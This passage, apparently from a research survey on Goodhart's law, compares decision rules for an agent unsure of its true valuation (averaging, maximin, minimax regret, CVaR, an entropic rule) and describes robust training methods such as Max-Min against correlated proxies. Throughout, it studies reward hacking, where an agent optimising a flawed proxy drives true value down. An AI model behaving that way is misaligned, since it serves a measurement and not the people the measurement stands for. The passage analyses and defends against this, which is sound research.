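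Armstrong expects this sensitivity when valuations are directly opposed, as when one assigns value to creating happy lives and the other only to preventing suffering. Compromise is easier when valuations conflict only because their goals require the same limited resources. A designer can check which case applies by looking for plans that do fairly well on every candidate valuation. B and D are such plans in the table, so moderate errors in the credences lead to moderate losses.

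### Whether a mixture is just another proxy

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that uncertainty over valuations solves the problem. He notes that a weighted average of imperfect valuations is itself an imperfect valuation. The average may be closer to the truth than any of the valuations in it, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails. But Demski sees no reason to think that it would fail less badly once optimised hard enough.

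Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on information that supports this point. A fixed mixture is also a proxy, and averaging the candidates adds no information about the true valuation beyond what the candidates and credences contain.

One reply is that an approximate valuation is safe if it is accurate enough on every plan. Suppose the mixture differs from the true valuation by at most ε on any plan. At worst, it overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε. For example, if the mixture is never off by more than 3 points, the agent can't lose more than 6. The danger is that the mixture may be far off on unfamiliar plans.

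Averaging also helps when one candidate includes something that another leaves out. In the hospital example, a proxy that counted only treatment hours drove maintenance to zero. Suppose the agent instead has 80% credence in that proxy and 20% in the true valuation, which counts both. It then maximises

log₂(treatment hours) + 0.2 × log₂(maintenance hours),

and chooses about 83 hours of treatment and 17 of maintenance. The true value is 10.4, slightly below its starting level of 10.6 and well short of the maximum of 11.3. But it doesn't collapse.

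This protection is missing when every candidate omits the same feature. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that a set of proxies can still leave out features that nobody can measure. According to Neth, fully optimising a proxy leaves things worse than they were if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition requires only a ranking of states, so a designer can consider it without putting numbers on the true valuation.

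### How much credence the true valuation needs

Demski's next objection applies when the candidate set does include the true valuation. The agent's credence in that valuation determines how it is traded off against the others, but doesn't reserve it a share of the resources, and it is guaranteed nothing unless that credence is above one half.

To see why, put every valuation on a scale from 0 to 1 and let w be the credence of the true one. The plan that is best by the true valuation averages at least w, so the plan the agent chooses must average at least w too. The other valuations can contribute at most 1 − w to that average. Therefore

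w × true score + (1 − w) ≥ w, which gives true score ≥ 2 − 1/w.

If the agent has 90% credence in the true valuation, the plan it chooses must score at least 0.89 on that valuation. At 60%, the minimum falls to 0.33. At 50% or below there is no guarantee, and the agent may choose the worst possible plan by the true valuation if that plan scores highly enough on the others.

Armstrong replied that this applies only if the true valuation is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that variable. The hospital example fits this reply, since giving the true valuation only 20% credence was enough to keep 17 hours of maintenance.

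But the hospital's true value falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero. Gains under other valuations can outweigh a limited loss, even a steep one. For example, if a valuation with 10% credence would lose 100 points, the agent will accept that loss whenever the other valuations gain more than about 11 points each. Demski was also reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources.

A more general reply is that the candidates will tend to agree. They are in the set because they fit the same evidence about what people want, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing the true one. Demski raised this possibility and thought it worth formalising. A simple version extends the calculation above. If the other valuations give the truly best plan an average score of at least m, then

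true score ≥ 1 − (1 − w)(1 − m)/w.

If the credence is only 20% and m is 0.9, the true score must be at least 0.6. If m is 0.75 or less, there is no guarantee.

The weakness is in m, which compares the truly best plan with the highest scores the other valuations give to any plan. Suppose a wider search finds a strange plan that the other valuations score ten times as highly as any earlier plan. Then m, which ranges from 0 to 1, falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the guarantee no longer holds. Demski expects something like this from a powerful optimiser, because there are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and some of them may score extremely well on most candidate valuations and terribly on a few.

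A commenter defended mixtures for a narrower problem, where designers reward something merely correlated with their goal. Suppose a school wants pupils to understand mathematics, and its two measures are exam marks and success in later courses. Understanding raises both, whereas drilling on past papers raises only exam marks. An agent unsure which measure is right will therefore often do better by producing understanding.

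Demski answered with the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. It could make an object that serves as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip, the agent will do better on average by making only paperclips. Uncertainty favours a plan that serves both goals only when that plan is efficient enough. The commenter's case is more hopeful because the measures have a common cause.

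Demski mentions a rule that would never reduce one valuation to zero for the sake of the others. The rule amounts to the Nash product with baselines at zero. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* treats it as a different way of averaging, which works with any valuation whose scores are never negative. The rule rejects A because A is worth 0 on V3. It would still reject A if V3 had a credence of one in a million, so a very unlikely valuation can rule out a plan. Demski suspects the rule has problems, and offers it only to show that alternatives exist.

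### When the credences themselves are wrong

Defenders of averaging can argue that once designers have quantified their uncertainty, it is best to maximise the expected value. Demski accepts this if the probabilities accurately capture what the designers believe. The probabilities in a working system are more likely to be a rough approximation, so the question is how good the approximation has to be.

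In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant suggested Bayesian estimation as a remedy for ordinary noise, but noted that it often takes too much computation. Four months later, Demski no longer thought that it fully solved even this problem. The agent needs calibration, meaning that its estimates are not systematically too high or too low at any level. If plans with estimates above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will start to lower such estimates, but a Bayesian agent whose candidates are all wrong may never do so.

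This correction can change which plan the agent chooses, because a plan with an estimate of 0.989 now ranks above one with 0.995. But calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection against extreme plans of a kind the agent has rarely tried.

A team at the AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, examined this dispute in *AISC team report* (2023). They agree with Armstrong that if an ideal agent's probabilities include everything the designers know about how the proxy can go wrong, maximising the expected true value is the best policy and the agent's forecasts will be right on average. Some of the team's simulations show that such an agent would often reject the plans with the highest proxy scores.

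In a simple example, the plans' true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for half the plans and 10 for the other half, and the agent can't tell which plans are which. A plan with a proxy score of 2 was probably measured accurately, so its expected true value is 1.1. A plan that scores 5 was almost certainly measured badly, so its expected true value is 0.05. The ideal agent therefore prefers the plan that scores 2.

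If the agent wrongly believes that all the errors are small, it will expect a plan with a score of 5 to be worth 4.6, and choose it. The agent is still averaging correctly over its own beliefs, but those beliefs are a faulty proxy for the ideal ones. The AI Safety Camp team call this a second-level Goodhart's law. Adding a probability distribution over the agent's possible mistakes would move the problem up another level, and they doubt that further levels would help. They still expect the first level of Bayesian reasoning to reduce the damage.

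### Opponents who can predict the agent

Demski's last objection is that an agent facing an adversary may need to randomise. Under the averaging rule with fixed credences, randomising never helps, because a lottery over plans can't have a higher average than the best plan in it. But it can help if someone can respond to the agent's rule. A comment on Armstrong's 2021 post gives the example of a driver who must cross ground where an opponent has laid landmines. If there are two roads and one mine, an opponent who can predict the driver's choice will always mine the road the driver takes. A driver who flips a coin will avoid the mine half the time.

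The driver could in principle do this calculation with ordinary probabilities, by including a model of how the opponent responds. Demski objects that the simple argument for averaging leaves this out. The opponent need not be a person, because a system that searches through many possible programs or valuations might produce one that pursues its own goals. Even with no opponent, designers may want a guarantee that holds however their assumptions fail. Demski thinks quantilisers, which choose at random among the better actions a trusted policy might take, address part of this problem.

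By the end of the exchange, Armstrong and Demski were closer to agreement than they had seemed. Armstrong accepted that the true valuation has to be in the set, and thought it unclear whether extra information about human values could remove the problem completely. Demski claimed only that nobody had made a clear case for maximising expected value under heavy optimisation, not that doing so is wrong. If the credences are right, averaging can't do worse in expectation than following the most likely valuation. But Armstrong's point about steep losses and the argument from overlap both depend on how the candidate valuations score plans that nobody has judged, and a stronger optimiser will find more such plans.

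## Judging each plan by its worst score or largest regret

In the table of four plans, the averaging rule chooses B. If V3 is correct, B is worth 20, while C is worth 55. Designers who doubt their credences, or who couldn't accept a score of 20, can use a rule that gives more weight to each plan's bad cases.

### Three rules

Maximin, which appeared earlier, compares plans by their lowest scores across the candidate set.

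Minimax regret selects the plan whose largest regret across the valuations is smallest. A plan's regret under a valuation is the best score any available plan gets on that valuation, minus the plan's own score. On V1 the best score is A's 100, so D, with 68, has a regret of 32.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance. It averages a plan's scores over only the worst cases, up to a fraction of the total probability that the designers choose. If they choose one half, D's worst cases are V3, with a credence of 0.2 and a score of 45, and V2, with a credence of 0.3 and a score of 65:

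(0.2 × 45 + 0.3 × 65) / 0.5 = 57.

| Plan | Lowest score | Regret on V1, V2, V3 | Largest regret | Average over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 55, 55 | 55 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 10, 15, 35 | 35 | 38 |
| C | 55 | 45, 10, 0 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 45 | 32, 0, 10 | 32 | 57 |

Maximin chooses C, while minimax regret and CVaR both choose D. CVaR would choose C if its fraction were below 40%, and B if it were above about 93%. At 100%, CVaR is the averaging rule.

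Unlike maximin, CVaR depends on how likely the bad cases are, so V3 has less effect on it as the credence in V3 falls. But scores above the cut-off don't affect it. With a fraction of one half, A would still score 6 if it were worth a million on V1. Designers also have to justify the fraction they choose.

All three rules need a common unit. If we multiply every V3 score by ten, the minimax regret choice changes from D to C. Minimax regret doesn't need a common zero point, though, because adding a constant to every score on a valuation leaves the regrets unchanged.

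### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out Rawls's three conditions:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

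Stephen Gardiner's example fits all three. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would sensibly take the second option.

The choice between C and D is less clear. Choosing C over D loses 13 points if V1 is correct and 10 if V2 is, but gains 10 if V3 is. Rawls's conditions would support C only if a score of 45 were close to intolerable and points above 55 were worth little.

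Sunstein objects that the argument is trivial when choosing the safer option gives up almost nothing, and that in real policy disputes it usually gives up a lot. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin chooses the first because its worst outcome is one point better, which is reasonable only if that point matters enormously. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and how much we would give up by following maximin to avoid it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

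Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser knows the probabilities. If nobody can say anything about them, the chooser cannot weigh a tiny chance of disaster against a large chance of gain. The reply is weaker when people can put limits on the probabilities, and Sunstein thinks they usually can.

Maximin also makes it hard for an agent to learn. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that the rule amounts to considering every possible assignment of credences. If the evidence is possible under every candidate, updating all of these assignments produces the same full set. So if evidence reduced V3's credence from 20% to one in a million, a maximin agent would still choose C because of V3. Gardiner would avoid this problem by considering only realistic threats,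 but deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgement of probability.

A maximin agent may still gamble recklessly on matters of fact. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares describes a player who faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | Win $2 |
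| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | Win $10 |

A player who applies maximin to the two boxes compares the drawers' lowest averages, which are $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The player therefore opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. An agent that takes the minimum over valuations but averages over what might happen in the world has the same weakness, because it is cautious only about the valuations.

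### How regret depends on the list of plans

Suppose the designers add a valuation on which all four plans score between 1 and 2. Maximin would then choose between B, C and D by differences of less than a point. No plan's regret on the new valuation could exceed 1, so minimax regret would still choose D. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason for planners to prefer regret. A planner who looks only at the highest possible cost may let one disastrous scenario determine the choice, even if no decision makes much difference in that scenario.

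They compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average over the two scenarios would have given 0.325, the lowest any rule could achieve, so minimax regret was only about 0.004 worse despite ignoring the probabilities.

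Minimax regret can also give steadier recommendations than the averaging rule when the credences are close. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one broke and −10,000 if ten did. Going back is worth 0 in both cases. Checking first is worth 5,001 if one broke and −4,999 if ten did. The averaging rule recommends checking if the two cases are equally likely, going back if the probability of ten breakages is 51%, and carrying on if it is 49%. Minimax regret recommends checking whatever the probability, because checking is never more than 4,999 points worse than the best option.

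The main weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan the rule chooses. Adding a plan F that scores 110 on V1, 20 on V2 and 10 on V3 raises the best V1 score from 100 to 110, so D's largest regret rises from 32 to 42. B's largest regret stays at 35 and F's is 45, so the rule now chooses B. If F instead scored 200, −50 and −50, the rule would choose A.

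Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single best one in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. A firm competing for a contract could exploit this by submitting a second bid that it doesn't expect to win. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start. Maximin doesn't have this problem because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes, adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the others.

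A regret-minimiser who compares plans two at a time can also end up with cyclic preferences. Suppose three plans score (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) on three valuations. The first plan's largest regret against the second is 2, while the second's against the first is 3, so the regret-minimiser prefers the first. By the same arithmetic, they prefer the second to the third and the third to the first.

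This problem can't be fixed without losing what makes the rule distinctive. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise some continuous function of the regrets that never falls when a regret rises. They prove that if such a rule's comparison of two options never depends on a third, the rule must be equivalent to averaging with some set of probabilities. Designers who want to use minimax regret therefore need to control which plans go on the list, which is difficult when the agent generates the plans itself.

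Minimax regret also ignores evidence that makes a valuation unlikely without ruling it out. Halpern and Leung correct this by giving each hypothesis a weight and multiplying its regrets by that weight. The best-supported hypothesis has a weight of 1. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 of its 1,000 cupcakes are intact. Those 100 are more likely to be intact if only one cupcake broke than if ten did, so the weight of the ten-breakage case falls to about 0.385. The largest weighted regret is then about 3,850 for carrying on and 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on.

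In the table of four plans, credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. B's weighted regrets are 10, 9 and 14, and D's are 32, 0 and 4, so the weighted rule chooses B. If evidence keeps accumulating for one hypothesis, the rule's choices approach those of the averaging rule.

### A rule between averaging and maximin

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Ely Hahami and colleagues, derives a rule that has averaging at one extreme and maximin at the other. Imagine an adversary who looks at a plan and then distorts the credences to make it look bad. The adversary has to pay for the distortion. The price is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the distorted credences q have moved from the original credences p. The plan's score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

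score = minimum over q of [ Σ qᵢVᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ].

A short derivation finds this minimum:

1. Let Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ / β), and let rᵢ = pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ / β) / Z. The numbers rᵢ add up to 1, so the adversary could use them as credences.
2. Rearranging the definition of rᵢ gives Vᵢ = β log(pᵢ / rᵢ) − β log Z.
3. Substituting this into the adversary's total turns it into β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / rᵢ) − β log Z.
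4. The sum in that expression is the divergence of q from r, which is never negative and is zero only when q = r. The adversary therefore chooses r, leaving

score = −β log Σ pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ / β).

This is the entropic rule. When β is very large, the penalty for changing the credences keeps the adversary close to the original ones, and the score approaches the plan's average. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and the adversary puts all the credence on the valuation under which the plan scores lowest.

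| Plan | β = 1,000 | β = 20 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.9 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| B | 63.6 | 45.3 | 28.0 |
| C | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| D | 62.5 | 60.2 | 52.8 |

The rule chooses B when β is above about 240, D when β is between about 7 and 240, and C when β is below about 7.

With β at 20, the adversary facing plan B raises the credence of V3 from 20% to 71%. This lowers B's average from 64 to 30.9, and adding the adversary's penalty of 14.4 gives a total of 45.3. Against plan D, the adversary raises V3 only to 43%, which lowers the average from 62.5 to 57.5 with a penalty of 2.7. The adversary can't lower plan C's average, because C scores 55 on every valuation.

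CVaR has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary can distort the credences without penalty, but only up to a cap. If the fraction is one half, the adversary can at most double each credence.

If a plan's scores follow a bell curve, the entropic score is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions this is only an approximation, and it can be badly wrong when β is small. With β at 5, the approximation gives plan B a score of −14.4, although B scores at least 20 under every valuation. If designers estimate the exact entropic score from a sample of valuations and β is small, a single extremely low score can determine the result. For distributions in which extreme scores are common, Hahami and colleagues suggest using CVaR instead.

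### Armstrong's argument against minima

Armstrong's 2021 post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, compares averaging with taking a minimum when the agent doesn't know which variables people care about. The previous section described the post's goods, which add value roughly in proportion to their amount, and its necessities, without which the goods are worth nothing. The third kind of variable is hazards, which may be disastrous if they become negative. Happiness might be a hazard, if suffering is the negative end of the same scale.

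Only some of the variables of each kind really matter, and the agent knows how many but not which. Each possible selection gives one candidate valuation. The post's formulas contain several slips in the indices, most of which a commenter listed. Corrected, a candidate valuation is

(sum of the selected goods) × (1 if every selected necessity is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−h) over the selected hazards),

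where h is the level of a hazard.

Armstrong averages this over every selection. If n of the N variables of some kind matter, each appears in n/N of the selections. A good therefore counts for n/N of its amount, and a hazard for n/N of its penalty. Losing one necessity multiplies the expected value of the goods by 1 − n/N.

The alternative to averaging is to score each outcome by the lowest value any selection gives it. This makes little difference for hazards. A hazard at −10 carries a penalty of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If one hazard in ten matters, the average includes a penalty of about 2,200 and the minimum includes all 22,000, so avoiding the hazard greatly improves the score under either rule.

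For goods, Armstrong thinks the minimum is worse. If five of ten possible goods matter, the minimum counts only the five currently lowest, so the agent gains nothing by increasing the others. But goods are by definition things people would trade against each other. If a low level of one were especially bad, it would belong among the necessities or hazards.

The rules differ most over necessities. If any possible necessity is lost, the goods no longer affect the minimum score, because at least one possible selection includes that necessity. The maximin agent therefore behaves as if every candidate were essential. Armstrong imagines 10²⁴ possible necessities, of which only one matters. Suppose giving up one of these variables would raise the goods from 1,000 to 1,500. The averaging agent accepts, because the loss reduces the expected value of the goods by only one part in 10²⁴. The maximin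 agent would refuse however large the gain.

Maximin does worse if one possible necessity is already lost. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, only one matters, and the goods stand at 1,000. The agent can take a gamble that reduces the goods to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the lost variable. If it declines, its lowest expected score is 0, which occurs when the lost variable is the one that matters. If it gambles, its lowest expected score is one billionth. An agent following maximin therefore gambles, which cuts the expected value under the averaging rule from 999 to about 1.

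This is an extreme version of Anderson and Zachary's disaster scenario, in which one bad case determines the decision although the agent can barely affect it. Two other cautious rules do better, since both favour declining the gamble. Under minimax regret, declining has a largest regret of one billionth, while accepting has a largest regret of 999. The entropic rule, with β at 100, scores declining at 686 and accepting at about 1. Minimax regret still has the problem with the 10²⁴ variables, though less severely. It rules out giving up one variable to raise the goods from 1,000 to 1,500, but allows it if the goods more than double.

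### Whether caution can be built into the average

Armstrong admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the averaged valuation was carefully designed, while the minimum was just applied to its parts. A better minimum would need valuations that reflect how people trade one thing against another, and building those would take much the same work as designing a good average.

Armstrong concludes from this that anyone with a good reason for using a minimum can build that reason into the average, though he calls this general claim "not fully proven". If averaging leads to some problem, designers can ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then change the valuations to match. If theorems showed that a minimum limits the damage, designers could use those theorems to improve the average. Armstrong allows that a minimum might be safer in practice, because people may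 be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences.

The entropic rule supports the claim. For any fixed β, it ranks the plans in the same order as averaging −exp(−V / β), a transformed version of each valuation in which losing a point matters more at low scores than at high ones. Designers can therefore reproduce the imagined adversary's ranking by averaging the transformed valuations. As β falls towards zero, the ranking approaches maximin's. Soares makes a similar argument about money. Someone who turns down a bet with a positive average payoff in dollars can still be maximising expected value, because a ruinous loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

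Changing the credences instead of the valuations doesn't always work. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, three options have the following costs.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Option x has the lowest worst cost, 4, but no set of probabilities makes it the best choice. A coin flip between y and z has average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, each lower than x's cost. x has a lower average cost than z only if scenario A has a probability of at least 75%, and then y costs at most 1.25 on average, while x costs at least 3.75.

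If the agent can choose lotteries, this obstacle usually disappears. Lim and Park treat the decision as a game against an opponent who picks the credences. When the game has an equilibrium, the maximin or minimax-regret choice also has the highest average score under the opponent's credences. Statisticians call these credences a least favourable prior.

In the table of four plans, the lottery with the smallest worst-case regret gives B a 47% chance and D a 53% chance. The matching credences are 53% for V1, 0% for V2 and 47% for V3. These credences come from the list of plans and would change with it. The designers' own credences were 50%, 30% and 20%, and nothing they know about people's values suggests that V2 is impossible. They would have to solve the worst-case problem before they could build this kind of caution into the average by adjusting their credences.

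Lim and Park show that the gap between these credences and people's real beliefs can also make people want to abandon a rule once evidence arrives. A drug regulator may publish approval conditions that are optimal by a worst-case standard, then receive trial data that meet them and still want to reject the drug. An agent that averages using its own credences and updates them by Bayes' rule never has this reason to abandon its plan.

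### When an opponent chooses the bad case

Planning for the worst case seems right in the landmine example from the comments on Armstrong's post. The driver doesn't know where the mines are, only that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit one. For each way of choosing a route, the driver should consider the worst placement of the mines, because the opponent will have looked for it too.

For example, suppose a driver can take a short road worth 100 or a long road worth 60, but an opponent has mined one of them, making it worth 0. If the driver thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, he expects 50 from the short road and 30 from the long one, so he takes the short road. An opponent who foresees this mines the short road, and the driver gets 0.

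If the driver takes the short road with probability s, the average result is 60(1 − s) when the mine is on the short road and 100s when it is on the long one. The worse average is highest when the two are equal, at s = 0.375. The driver then averages 37.5 wherever the mine is.

Accurate credences about the mine don't give the driver this protection. The opponent's best strategy is to mine the short road 62.5% of the time, which makes both roads worth 37.5 on average. Under the averaging rule, always taking the short road is therefore as good as any other choice, but a watchful opponent would soon exploit it.

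Armstrong's claim can still hold if the average includes a model of how the opponent reacts to the driver's strategy. Soares likewise argues that an agent that maximises expected value becomes defensive once it has evidence of a real adversary, whereas a maximin agent stays defensive however favourable the evidence. But the average then still contains a minimum, because it includes the opponent's search for the worst case.

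An agent that is uncertain about the right valuation may face something like an opponent, even though nobody chose people's values to defeat it. Someone could tamper with the evidence the agent learns from, and a powerful search for high-scoring plans can have a similar effect without anyone intending harm.

### When designers can't state their credences

Armstrong's averages also assume that the agent knows how many variables of each kind matter, or at least has probabilities for them. Sunstein argues that people sometimes have no basis for assigning probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. An example is a bet on a ball drawn from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where the bettor wins $1,000 for blue and pays $1,000 for green. Critics such as Milton Friedman reply that people's choices reveal probabilities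 anyway. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices reveal probabilities too, which doesn't show that those probabilities are well founded.

One response is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this as arbitrary as any other assumption. It also affects the decision, since with equal credences in V1, V2 and V3 the averaging rule selects D instead of B.

Designers may still be able to give a range of credences. Anderson and Zachary describe a rule that scores each option by its lowest average across all the probabilities the planner considers possible. Suppose the designers are sure only that V1's credence lies between 40% and 60%, with the rest split three to two between V2 and V3. B's average could be as low as 58.8 and D's as low as 61.4, so designers following the rule would choose D. The rule is the same as averaging if the designers narrow the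 range to a single set of credences, and the same as maximin if they allow every possible set.

An agent following this rule can turn down very favourable bets if its range of credences is very wide. Soares imagines a tennis match that has already finished, between players so unequal that one was almost certain to win, though the agent can't tell which. If the agent allows every credence from 0% to 100%, it would refuse a bet on either player even at a billion to one, because each bet is certain to lose at one end of the range. If it could rule out credences below 1% for both players, it would accept either bet.

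## Training an agent against several possible rewards

To apply maximin to the table of four plans, we only have to find the lowest number in each row. A learning agent has no such table, and it may face infinitely many candidate rewards. It starts with some policy and adjusts it thousands of times in whatever direction raises its reward.

The averaging rule needs no new training method, because a weighted average of rewards is itself a reward. Maximin is harder because the worst reward depends on the agent's current behaviour. When the agent improves on one candidate reward, another may become the worst. Researchers have therefore looked for sets of rewards for which a formula gives the worst case for any policy, so that the agent can train on that formula instead of searching the whole set at every step.

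### Rewards within a given angle of the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues give such a formula for the set of all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. As before, each reward is a direction in the space of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. All the candidate rewards have the same length as the proxy, and we can set that length to 1.

1. Split the policy's occupancy measure into a part along the proxy's direction, of length a, and a part perpendicular to it, of length b. The policy's proxy reward is a.
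2. A reward at angle θ to the proxy consists of cos θ in the proxy's direction and sin θ in some perpendicular direction.
3. The worst perpendicular direction is the one exactly opposite to the policy's own perpendicular part. Under that reward, the policy earns a cos θ − b sin θ. If a is positive, rewards at smaller angles do less harm.
4. Dividing by cos θ, which is the same for every policy, leaves

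score = a − b × tan θ.

Perpendicular behaviour has no effect on the proxy, but the true reward might penalise it, so the formula includes a penalty for it. The penalty per unit is 0.36 when θ is 20 degrees, 1 at 45 degrees and 5.7 at 80 degrees, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

In the earlier example, an agent had three hours for one-hour easy jobs and two-hour hard jobs. Maximising the total number of jobs led it to do no hard ones, which were the only ones that counted. For an agent that does e easy jobs and h hard ones, the worst-case score is proportional to

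(e + h) − tan θ × |e − h|.

With θ at 45 degrees, this is twice the smaller of e and h. The agent therefore does one job of each kind, for a true reward of 1. It could have earned at most 1.5, by doing only hard jobs. If the designers had assumed an angle below about 18 degrees, the agent would still have done three easy jobs.

Averaging the possible rewards would not have helped here. The set is symmetrical around the proxy, so if every direction in it is equally likely, the average reward has the same direction as the proxy, and an agent trained on it does three easy jobs.

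The worst-case score is the lowest of many linear functions, so it has no local peaks where training could get stuck below the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues did not test this score in their main experiments, which concern early stopping. Designers could estimate the upper limit on θ from the amount of data used to learn the reward, or from experts' judgements of a sample of behaviour.

### Rewards correlated with the proxy

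The angle gives a rare action the same weight as a common one, but designers usually know how well a proxy works only for ordinary behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) therefore defines the candidate set as every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy over the behaviour of a reference policy.

The paper rescales the proxy and each candidate reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. It derives the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument follows the same steps as the one for angles.

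1. Every candidate can be written as r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z. Here Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy.
2. Let g be the agent's average proxy reward. The reference policy averages 0, so g is the agent's gain, and the proxy part of the candidate contributes r × g.
3. For each action in each state, let L be the agent's frequency divided by the reference policy's frequency. The average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour is the chi-squared divergence, χ². It is zero if the agent copies the reference policy.
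4. The change in behaviour that produces the proxy gain accounts for g² of this divergence. The remaining χ² − g² comes from changes unrelated to the proxy, and the worst possible Z penalises all of them. It costs the agent √(χ² − g²).

The worst case is therefore

guaranteed gain = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Dividing by r gives a penalty of √(1 − r²)/r for behaviour unrelated to the proxy. This is tan θ again, where r = cos θ.

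For example, if an agent makes a single decision and always picks an action that the reference policy picks one time in ten, the χ² divergence is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. It falls to 4.5 if the reference policy picks that action two times in eleven.

Suppose r is 0.4 and the agent's proxy gain is 2. With a divergence of 4.5, the guaranteed gain is

0.4 × 2 − 0.917 × √(4.5 − 4) = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

The true reward must then rise by at least 0.15 of its standard deviation under the reference policy. With a divergence of 9, the result is

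0.4 × 2 − 0.917 × √(9 − 4) = 0.80 − 2.05 = −1.25.

This guarantees no improvement. The true reward might still rise, but it could fall by as much as 1.25 standard deviations.

The guarantee is positive only if χ² is below g²/(1 − r²), which is 4.76 in this example. Since χ² can't be lower than g², which is 4, the agent has very little room to change anything that doesn't raise the proxy. If r were 0.9, the limit would be about 21.

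### The training method

Liu and colleagues build on occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2025. Laidlaw and colleagues count it as reward hacking when an agent optimises a correlated proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the rescaled units, ORPO maximises

g − √(1 − r²) × √χ².

ORPO penalises the whole divergence, including the part that produces the proxy gain. Its penalty also rises much less than the worst-case formula's as the proxy gets worse. When the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.44 to 0.99 in ORPO and from 0.48 to 9.9 in the worst-case formula.

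Liu and colleagues call their own method Max-Min. It works as follows:

1. Run the reference policy and record the mean and standard deviation of the proxy.
2. Run the agent's current policy and rescale its proxy rewards.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio L for each action.
4. Use these ratios to estimate χ² and the worst-case score.
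5. Adjust the policy to raise the score, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, then return to step 2.

Language models don't need the classifier, because they assign a probability to every answer and the ratio can be calculated from those probabilities.

The candidate set includes some very strange rewards, such as one that penalises a single action in a single situation. In a variant called Linear Max-Min, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. The adversary then chooses only the weights, which must still satisfy the correlation constraint. No single formula gives the worst weights, but a standard solver can find them at each step if the features are first transformed to be uncorrelated.

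Designers can also use the adversary's weights to find where a policy is vulnerable. In a traffic simulation, the worst weights for the Max-Min policy were 0.96 on the gap between vehicles and at most 0.02 on speed and acceleration. Designers could then check whether the proxy treats the gap correctly.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each with a known flaw in the proxy:

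- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a motorway. The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown levels. The proxy leaves out political costs.
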